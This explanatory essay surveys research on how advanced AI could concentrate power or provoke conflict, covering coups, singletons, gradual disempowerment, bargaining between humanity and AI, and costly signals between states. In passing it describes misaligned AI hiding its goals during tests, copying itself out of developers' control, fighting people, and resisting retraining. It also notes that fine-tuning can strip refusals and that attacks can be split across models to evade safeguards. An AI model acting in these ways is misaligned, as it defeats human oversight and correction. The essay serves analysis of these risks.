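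Dividing control works only if the people who share it make independent judgements. Suppose a large military operation needs approval from three officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 per cent. But if all three always follow the same AI adviser, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has compromised it, that chance rises to at least 5 per cent.

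AI companies would also have to protect their models from their own executives. Forethought suggests keeping logs of how staff use powerful models, giving different human teams control over different stages of development, and letting outside auditors examine models and training data. Autonomous weapons could have an off-switch that works whatever the AI does.

Sharing powerful AI more widely makes it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage, but it can also help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought would therefore share strategic planning tools widely and give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems. It would restrict access to military AI and have several government bodies oversee it. Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

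A leader trying to seize power might try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But a government may not need to change a supplier's terms if it can find another supplier. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day.

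Many people who might seize power are probably opportunists who may never plan a coup but might take an easy chance if one appeared. Safeguards could prevent such chances, even if a determined plotter could eventually get around them. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards early, before any of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

### Seizing power to stop someone else

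Fear of someone else's coup can also motivate a coup. Suppose a president thinks the head of an AI company will soon be able to overthrow the government. Taking over the company would remove the threat, but also give the president exclusive access to its models. If the company's head expects a takeover, they have a reason to act first. Davidson told Filan that a president would want to stop a company coup if one seemed plausible, though he thinks a president's main motive for a coup would be to centralise power.

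This is a commitment problem within one country. The president can promise not to abuse the company's models after taking them over, and the company's executive can promise never to use them against the state, but both promises are hard to trust once one side has overwhelming power. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because each side has to guess what the other is preparing.

Safeguards that both sides can check would help most. If independent auditors found no sign of hidden loyalties and reported to legislators from every major party, a president would have a weaker excuse for seizing the company. If the company could challenge a seizure in court before the government took its models, its executives would have less reason to strike first.

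## Is it safer for power over AI to be concentrated or divided?

If a president and a company head each fear a coup by the other, both would be safer under an authority strong enough to stop either of them, but nothing would then stop the authority. States face the same problem. If state A controlled all advanced AI, it could end its race with state B, keep others from getting dangerous weapons and stop smaller countries from fighting, but it could also rule the rest of the world however it liked. If A, B and many others had AI of similar strength, none could rule the others, but they might race or fight, and dangerous tools would be harder to contain.

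### The case for a single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. A singleton could let people live in different ways, with as much freedom as they have in a liberal democracy.

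Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, for example by banning a race to AGI and enforcing the ban. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international bodies. However, the break-up of empires has greatly increased the number of independent states since 1945, which makes this trend less clear.

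*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes a more urgent argument for central control. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If anyone could instead make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would use it for extortion or revenge, and many cities would soon be in ruins. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make a disaster on this scale extremely likely, unless governments gain far stronger powers to prevent it. Bostrom defines such a disaster as one at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

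Punishment would not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and governments would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

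But surveillance at home would not stop governments from attacking each other. If a new weapon gave a huge advantage to whoever struck first, states would need an authority above them to ban it and inspect for violations. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could fill this role. He also doubts that the world could wait until the danger was obvious to set up such an authority. Both superpowers in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

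Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to want governments that can stop acts almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, but no reason to give them control over everything else. It is hard to limit their power in this way, because surveillance that can find bomb-makers can also be used to find dissidents.

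### The case for dividing power

Bostrom also explains that people under a bad singleton, such as a bad world government, would have no other country to flee to or learn from. When there are many countries, one with ruinous policies usually falls behind its neighbours, and its people can emigrate or copy what works elsewhere. In 1989, for example, East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and thousands left through Hungary before the Berlin Wall fell.

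James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, applied a similar idea within one country. He didn't expect officials to be virtuous, so he wanted each branch of government to have the means and a selfish motive to resist the others. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends this idea to AI. It treats some AI systems as a fourth force in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes several overlapping centres of authority so that each of the four can check the others. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with working institutions. It is also hard to see how an AI system could check the company that owns it, unless someone else controlled its training.

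According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. European coalitions defeated Napoleon this way, but it took more than a decade and several wars, so balancing protected states' independence better than peace.

Coalitions might also form too slowly to keep up with AI. If an intelligence explosion took a year, a coalition might still be negotiating when it ended. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while nobody is overwhelmingly better than everyone else at planning and acting. They add that the spread of AI could preserve some checks, and that stability could improve in areas where AI helps defenders more than attackers.

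### One AGI project or several?

Western governments could face this choice if they consider merging their countries' AGI efforts into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one project and several would affect racing, security and power.

Merging Western companies' AI projects would end the race between them, and fewer projects could mean fewer chances of a disastrous mistake. If each of three projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 27 per cent. But if pressure to beat China raised the merged project's risk to 30 per cent, the merger would make things worse. Competition can also help safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. And regulation could slow all the companies down without a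 merger.

Pooling chips in a single project could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which could cancel much of the benefit. A government that had created a project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause. It is unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would give foreign spies a stronger reason to attack.

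Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A lone project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, since it would have no competitors to lose business to, and fewer outside experts could expose a hidden loyalty in them. Its charter could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could drop that rule once it was powerful enough. Forethought's best guess is therefore that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately argues only against centralisation, acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

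Separate companies may not be independent of each other, though, if they answer to the same government. The Fable 5 shutdown and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI already answer in part to the same president. Keeping the companies separate protects the public much better if courts and legislators can stop the government from directing them all.

An international project to build AGI would put more than one government in charge. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for creating one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. How the project is governed could then matter to countries outside it, since they might have to live under rules they had no part in writing.

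### How competition could push people aside

Divided power can also lead to a multipolar failure, in which competition among many companies and states pushes human interests aside even though nobody seizes power and no war breaks out.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with each other and soon need almost no human workers. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need gradually run out.

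Critch then varies the story so that, in one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate to keep up while some countries loosen their rules to attract business. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more remains, whoever takes each step. Shutting down one company would do little if another took its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as building AI systems that strongly prefer to keep humanity alive and in charge.

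The story's ending is much harder to believe than its earlier steps, in which companies automate because their competitors do. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders would tell it not to destroy the air they breathe, and keeping people alive would cost such a rich economy very little. Boards might stop checking their systems' decisions because checking slowed the company down. But everyone would die only if the systems were also imperfectly aligned, or if the companies failed to reach an agreement that could save their own shareholders' lives.

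*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully how people could lose influence. People steer the economy and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as what to buy and whom to vote for. They also have influence because neither can function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, leaving people with less power as customers. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' taxes and labour would also have less reason to listen to them.

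Each change could speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying against limits on it. Students have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. States that insist on human decisions in defence or economic planning may fall behind states that don't.

People might not resist at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. They would be twice as rich but would have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. If competition from AI companies raised the price of food and energy fivefold, people whose incomes had doubled could buy only 40 per cent as much food and energy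 as before.

A world government would not necessarily prevent this. It would face no pressure from rival states, but with enough AI it would need its citizens as little as those states would have needed theirs. Its citizens would also have no other country to move to.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios wrongly treat society as passive. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that could slow it. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Countries will also react differently. The European Union's social protections may soften the effect of job losses, while China's government can tightly control how companies use AI. "Social singularity" is Jedlička's term for the point at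 which the expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt a gradual slide everywhere at once. But resistance can fail, as the textile workers' did, and Jedlička accepts that some countries or periods could still follow the gradual path. Protest would be weaker if the police and army no longer depended on people. A violent struggle between those who live off AI and those who have lost their jobs to it could also be a disaster.

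### Four arrangements compared

The table gives a rough judgement of four ways to distribute control over the most powerful AI.

| Who has control | War between states | Coup | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | High if rivals expect its government to take over the models | High, since a few executives control everything | Low if security holds | No competitors to race, but few outsiders able to find mistakes |
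| One state | High during its rise, lower once it dominates | High, especially if AI replaces soldiers | Low if security holds | Depends on how much it rushed to get ahead |
| A coalition of states | Low if the main rivals belong, otherwise much like one state | Lower if members can check each other | Moderate, since more people have access | More checks, but slower decisions in an emergency |
| Wide diffusion | Uncertain, since nobody dominates but many can race | Lower for a secret group, little changed for a leader who already commands the army | High | More developers who could make a fatal mistake, but also more people looking for problems |

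The best evidence is about how people misuse AI when it is widely available, because attackers used cheap open models in the cyberattacks of late 2026. But those attacks relied on known methods, so they provide little evidence about weapons that could kill millions. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That is mildly reassuring about spreading dangerous technology among governments, but an AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

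Military coups are rare in mature democracies, which supports dividing control, but that record comes from a time when plotters needed human soldiers. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face all worked for one company, so having a single developer doesn't rule out loss of control. But one incident can't show whether several developers would do better or worse. The judgements about a coalition rest almost entirely on argument rather than evidence.

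One arrangement can also turn into another. A company with a monopoly on AGI would probably keep it only as long as its government allowed. A coalition's strongest member could take over the project, or a spy could copy the project's models and spread them. On balance, a coalition that includes the main rivals looks safest but is probably also the hardest to create.

### The dangerous road to dominance

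How a single power comes to dominate matters even to people who would prefer to live under one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to stop every other AI programme by threats or force. If governments believe this, either a rival or the leader may launch a preventive attack.

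Some supporters hope a coalition of democracies could get far enough ahead in AI to press other countries into a peaceful agreement. They present this as the best available chance, but don't claim it will probably work. Countries outside the coalition would still see it pulling ahead of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the transition to concentrated power matters. Suppose the risk of a great-power war is 1 per cent a year while power stays divided. Suppose also that if one state tries to become dominant, the risk rises to 8 per cent a year for five years and then falls to 0.1 per cent a year.

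| Years from now | Chance of war if power stays divided | Chance of war if one state becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 34% |
| 20 | 18% | 35% |
| 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |

Dominance is more peaceful in the long run, but it takes about 46 years to make up for the dangerous start. Most of the people who took the risk would be old or dead by then. Removing all risk of war after the fifth year would bring the break-even point forward only to about 41 years. Cutting the annual risk from 8 to 2 per cent during the transition would bring it forward to about 11 years. The figures exclude other disasters that division might cause and the chance that the winner would be a tyrant.

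Amadori and colleagues note that the winning state might not remain stable at home, even after its foreign rivals give up. Its leaders could have spent years concentrating power and keeping secrets to win, and anyone who then seized the government would gain control of the whole world.

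## How does success or failure in alignment change the risk of conflict?

Whether power over AI is held by one company or spread widely, it depends on somebody controlling the systems. If alignment fails, AI systems could fight people in pursuit of their own goals. Conflict is still possible if alignment succeeds, because the systems will do what their owners want, and their owners may want to fight each other.

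### Could people and AI go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to a conflict between humanity and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan around people's reactions, and are roughly as powerful as people. War would harm both sides, so they should usually prefer a deal. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect to get 40 per cent of the total by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave each of them more than that.

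No split will satisfy both sides if they disagree enough about who would win. If people put their chance of victory at 90 per cent, they will demand at least 72 per cent. If the AI systems put theirs at 50 per cent, they will demand at least 40 per cent. The demands add up to 112 per cent.

Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be unusually likely. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons would harm people but not computers. Even developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. Some people may also refuse to believe that a machine could defeat them, and anyone certain of victory would hold out for 80 per cent. Two sides that were equally unsure could still reach a deal, but people and AI may draw different conclusions from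 the same evidence, and both would have reasons to bluff.

AI's growing strength also creates a commitment problem. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they could eventually improve themselves. People might attack while they could still win, and AI systems that foresaw this might attack first. Some obvious compromises would also shift power. If the AI systems accepted an off-switch, people could dictate terms afterwards. If people let the systems improve themselves, even within limits, the systems would be stronger in the next negotiation.

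Once a war began, it could be hard to limit. The table gives Goldstein's example, with people's payoff first in each cell.

| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| People limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| People fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often both held back with the help of what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many focal points work because both sides have similar things to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people.

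Goldstein proposes better tests of AI's abilities, limits on how fast it improves, and designs that make it reason more like people. Goldstein would also consider giving AI systems property rights, a role in democratic politics, or even a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that they would have more to lose from a war. But these measures would also give them more power, which could worsen the power shift. Limiting the pace of improvement looks more promising because it would also ease the rivalry between states.

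### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A commenter on the online version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubts that there would be one human side and one AI side. Goldstein replies that one AI system, or several acting together, would only need enough power to compete with states, and that they could even fight a guerrilla war without a government of their own. This is a fair answer to the doubt about the AI side, but humans might still be divided. If a system escaped from state A's control, state B might make a deal with it or let A fight alone.

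The bargaining model also applies only while the two sides have comparable strength. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein thinks human-level power covers a wide range of abilities, but another commenter disagrees. An intelligence explosion that took AI from much weaker than people to much stronger within months would leave little time for bargaining. A third commenter compares misaligned AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with.

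People choose how to train an AI system, can test copies of it, and may be able to change its goals before any dispute begins. No government has these options with a rival state. People lose them if the system hides its goals during tests or copies itself to computers its developers don't control. Goldstein's analysis is therefore most useful for the period after people have lost control of some AI systems but before those systems are strong enough to ignore people.

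A misaligned system might not seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the common argument that it would, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Critics reply that a system may have more direct ways to reach its goal, and that fighting humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a very capable system could use the direct method and seek power too. They accept that the danger may be smaller if a system's goal is limited in time and scope, or if it relies on habits learned in training rather than long-term plans. So some misaligned systems could be unreliable or harmful without starting a war.

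### What obedient AI does to a rivalry

A breakthrough in alignment makes state A less likely to lose control of a superintelligence, but more able to use it to dominate everyone else. An AI system that always obeys A will take A's side in every dispute, which may make state B more afraid. A could share its alignment methods with B to prevent accidents in both countries, but this would also make B's military AI more reliable.

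The trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe arises for a similar reason. Someone who wants to use AGI to take over a country needs a system that will carry out a long plan as instructed, which a badly misaligned system wouldn't do. Methods that make AI follow its users' wishes therefore also make it more useful to people with bad intentions.

Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and teaches them to refuse dangerous requests. But a small amount of further training can remove the refusals while leaving the assistant capable. Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly and can make the model more honest or more deceptive. For now, it is mainly available to developers and anyone else who has a copy of the model, which would include a government that took over an AI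 company.

Alignment can make the world safer overall even if it increases the risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AGI would cause a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, and that people would misuse aligned AGI to cause one 10 per cent of the time. Alignment would then reduce the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Risk from misalignment | Risk from misuse | Total risk |
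|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 9% | 13% |

Better alignment nearly doubles the risk of misuse here but cuts the total risk by about half. It would raise the total risk only if aligned AGI were more dangerous than misaligned AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase misuse.

The table covers only complete success and complete failure in alignment. Partial alignment could be worse than either, because a partly aligned system might obey well enough to help someone seize power and then pursue goals that nobody chose.

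Social measures seldom involve a trade-off between reducing misuse and reducing loss of control. Less racing, independent assessments before release and clear legal liability should reduce both. Sharing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is an exception. It lets more people study the model's safety and makes power less concentrated, but it also lets more people misuse the model.

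### Would refusing illegitimate orders solve this?

Developers could try to build AI that obeys its owners in most things but refuses to help with a coup or an unlawful attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI firmly committed to resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But developers might train this commitment imperfectly, and a would-be dictator could try to remove it by retraining the system. Companies may also hesitate to train AI this way, since few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions.

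An AI system could resist retraining, but its developers would then struggle to correct their mistakes. Suppose a company trains a system on its goals in 2030, and in 2032 a new chief executive decides to overthrow the government. A "dynamically" aligned system follows the company's wishes as they change, so it may help. A "statically" aligned system keeps its 2030 goals and refuses, but it would also keep those goals if the company found a serious flaw in them.

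One possible compromise is to require several independent bodies to approve any change to the system's goals. Its developers could still fix errors, but no single person could change its purpose. Like the proposals for dividing control of a robot army, this would fail if one leader controlled all the bodies.

Developers could also align a system with the interests of everyone it affects, not only those of its owner. A's system would then have a reason not to harm people in B. In principle, this would remove the trade-off, because the system would ignore nobody's interests. But whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it to serve narrower interests, and A's government would have a motive to do so.

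AI systems that refuse illegal orders would do more to prevent coups than to prevent wars, because a preventive strike on another country's data centres may be lawful under the attacker's constitution even if it breaks international law. A military AI system that refused to carry out any attack would reassure rivals, but a government would be reluctant to depend on it unless its rivals accepted the same restriction.

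### How aligned systems could still reach disaster

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its own user is not enough when many systems interact. Their users may have conflicting interests, and even systems with the same goal can choose incompatible ways of reaching it.

In one of their experiments, two AI drivers had to clear the way for emergency vehicles. The researchers trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations because their rules were incompatible, although each driver followed its own rules correctly. Two models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

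Conflicting interests add a further problem. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which language models from 2024 shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of how well current systems would do, but more capable systems won't necessarily do better, because greater ability can also help each one take more for its owner.

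AI systems that seem safe on their own can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues warn that someone could get around models' safeguards by splitting a cyberattack into steps and giving each step to a different model. Small faults that would be tolerable in one system could also compound when many systems interact, and studying a single system might not reveal this.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of the leading models that covered more than one system at a time. An army that tested one copy of an AI adviser might learn little about how hundreds of copies would act together in a crisis.

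### The race to commit first

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on how AI could change bargaining. Governments struggle to make believable promises because they can change their minds. AI systems might make more believable promises if their owners can program them to act in a certain way and let others inspect the program. But this can also make their threats more believable.

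The game of Chicken illustrates the danger. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In the version below, A and B are rival states in a dispute, and each can give way or stand firm. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A visibly commits to standing firm, B does best by giving way, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. A therefore gains by committing first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. B has the same incentive, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Clifton calls this competition to commit first a commitment race.

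Suppose two uncommitted sides would both give way, and A doesn't know whether B has already committed. With these payoffs, A can expect to gain from committing only if it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 10 per cent. That chance is likely to be lowest early on, so each side has a reason to commit before it knows much about the dispute. If a crash meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. The larger loss should make both sides more careful, but a misjudgement would do far more damage.

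Openness can lower or raise the risk of conflict. If A watches B closely, it may discover B's commitment in time to avoid making its own. But being watched also makes a commitment more valuable to B, because the commitment can only make A back down if A knows about it.

A commitment is most believable when nobody can cancel it, which also makes mistakes hard to undo. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. They also describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. People supervising a much faster AI system might have less time.

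Clifton suggests a safer kind of commitment, in which A binds itself to carry out a threat only if B rejects a particular split of the prize. If both sides do this and choose the same split, neither has to carry out its threat. But if A thinks a fair split gives B 40 per cent and B insists on 50, they still end up in conflict.

AI systems that can read each other's programs may also find ways to cooperate that people lack. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and cheats if it isn't. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching programs. Each AI system still has to check that the program it read actually controls the other side's actions.

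### Could threats do less harm?

Some researchers accept that AI systems will threaten each other and look for ways to limit the damage. One proposal is to give a system a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she burns her own money and Bob loses nothing.

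Clifton's payoffs show why both sides might accept this. The target loses 5 by giving in to an ordinary threat and 10 if it refuses and the threatener goes ahead. The threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 by carrying out the threat. If the target gives in 80 per cent of the time, it loses 6 on average. With a surrogate goal, the target loses nothing by refusing, so its average loss falls to 4. The threatener also does slightly better if it loses a little less by carrying out the surrogate threat than an ordinary one.

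The threatener can still extort something, however, and a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent will treat both threats alike. If Alice suspects that Bob's agent will ignore a threat to burn money, she will go back to threatening his business. The target may also be tempted to protect its surrogate goal with another, and to give up something each time to make the new threat more attractive. And a surrogate goal offers no protection against an enemy who wants to do harm for its own sake.

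Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Extra training and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, separate prompts have a model check a message for a surrogate threat, rewrite the message as the equivalent ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless.

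The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The experiments show that an agent can respond to a surrogate threat much as it would to a real one, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. They don't test whether a threatener would trust the agent to do so. The extra training used GPT-3.5, which is many generations behind current models.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, however the dispute would otherwise have gone. Such agreements are useful when rivals disagree about what would happen without a deal. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use another version of Chicken, in which a player can dare or swerve.

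| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement (A, B) | Payoffs with it (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

A coin toss to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5, so they reject the coin toss and crash. Under the agreement, the players first promise what they will do for each combination of answers, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", they crash only about 42 per cent of the time and otherwise both swerve.

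The other improvements come from letting B concede completely, which B would never normally choose because it is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. If both write "swerve", B concedes and A gives B 4 of the 8, so each ends up with 4 instead of 3. Every payoff in the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This leaves daring as attractive relative to swerving as it was before, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

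Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such agreements possible in many more randomly generated games. If the players can also sell a bet on the outcome to an outsider, an agreement exists in almost any game where their interests aren't completely opposed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method for AI systems that can read each other's programs. If their original choices would clash, the programs renegotiate and move to an outcome that is better for both.

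This method might not work in a real dispute. The players have to know what each outcome is worth to the other side. A leader might also dare more often because a crash has become less harmful, even though in theory there is no reason to. Crashes still happen, though less often. Most importantly, both players have to keep their promises after they see what the other has written. AI systems that can bind themselves might be able to do this, but two governments would first need a way to make their promises believable to each other.

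## How could rivals make agreements about AI that each can trust?

Suppose state A expects to develop powerful AI first and does not want to conquer state B. If B knew this, it would have less reason to race or to bomb A's data centres. But B can't rely on A's assurances alone, because a government that did plan to conquer B would offer the same ones. Patell and Guest ask what a country in A's position, in their case the United States, could do to be believed. They call the strategy restraint, which means choosing not to threaten a rival's survival even after gaining the power to do so.

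Restraint would benefit A as well as B, because a war with B would do A great harm even if A won. The United States made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

A government might also have to speak for its country's companies. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

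### Why B might doubt a sincere promise

The commitment problem applies here because A's promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A's good behaviour while B can still retaliate is weak evidence of what A would do later.

A's intentions can also change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In one of Patell and Guest's models, B compares the harm from a war now with the harm it would suffer if A turned aggressive later. If war would do B 20 units of harm and domination would do it 100, B keeps the peace only if it thinks A is at most 20 per cent likely to change. Suppose each election had a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance of at least one would be 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three, so B could trust the current president completely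 and still find the long-term risk too high to keep the peace.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal shows its sender's intentions because a party with other intentions would find it too costly to send. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Signal | Possible AI example | If A keeps its promise | If A breaks it |
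|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A's president publicly promises never to use AI against B's independence | A pays nothing | A damages its reputation |
| Sunk cost | A spends a large sum now on making its AI respect other countries' sovereignty | The money is gone | The money is gone |
| Instalment cost | A binds itself to fund such research for 20 years | A keeps paying | A keeps paying |
| Reducible cost | A places valuable AI chips in a neutral country | A keeps the benefit of the chips | A loses the chips |

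Sunk and instalment costs don't work well as signals of restraint. Suppose A would lose 20 in a war. If A's government is restrained, it would gain nothing by dominating B, so it would spend up to 20 on a signal that prevented the war. If it is aggressive and would gain 100 by dominating B later, it would spend up to 120. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to match whatever a restrained one spent. Spending can show that a state is ready to fight, as when it mobilises troops in a crisis, but it is poor evidence that a state will hold back once it has nothing to fear.

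Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what A would gain by attacking. If A would lose more than 100 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive government would keep it, so B would not need to know which kind of government A had.

The harm to A's reputation alone is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but A might no longer need anything from them. Reputation would still matter somewhat, since A's leaders might prefer being admired for their country's wealth and inventions to being hated as tyrants.

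Congress could make it harder for presidents to use force by insisting that they consult it first, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might meet neither condition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

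Putting chips in a neutral country is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits by breaking an agreement. A could keep using the chips over the internet, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If A attacked B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and B at once, which is harder than striking B alone.

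The size of the deposit is hard to set. Rapid growth could make today's deposit trivial, but one large enough to matter might be politically impossible. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as A's economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

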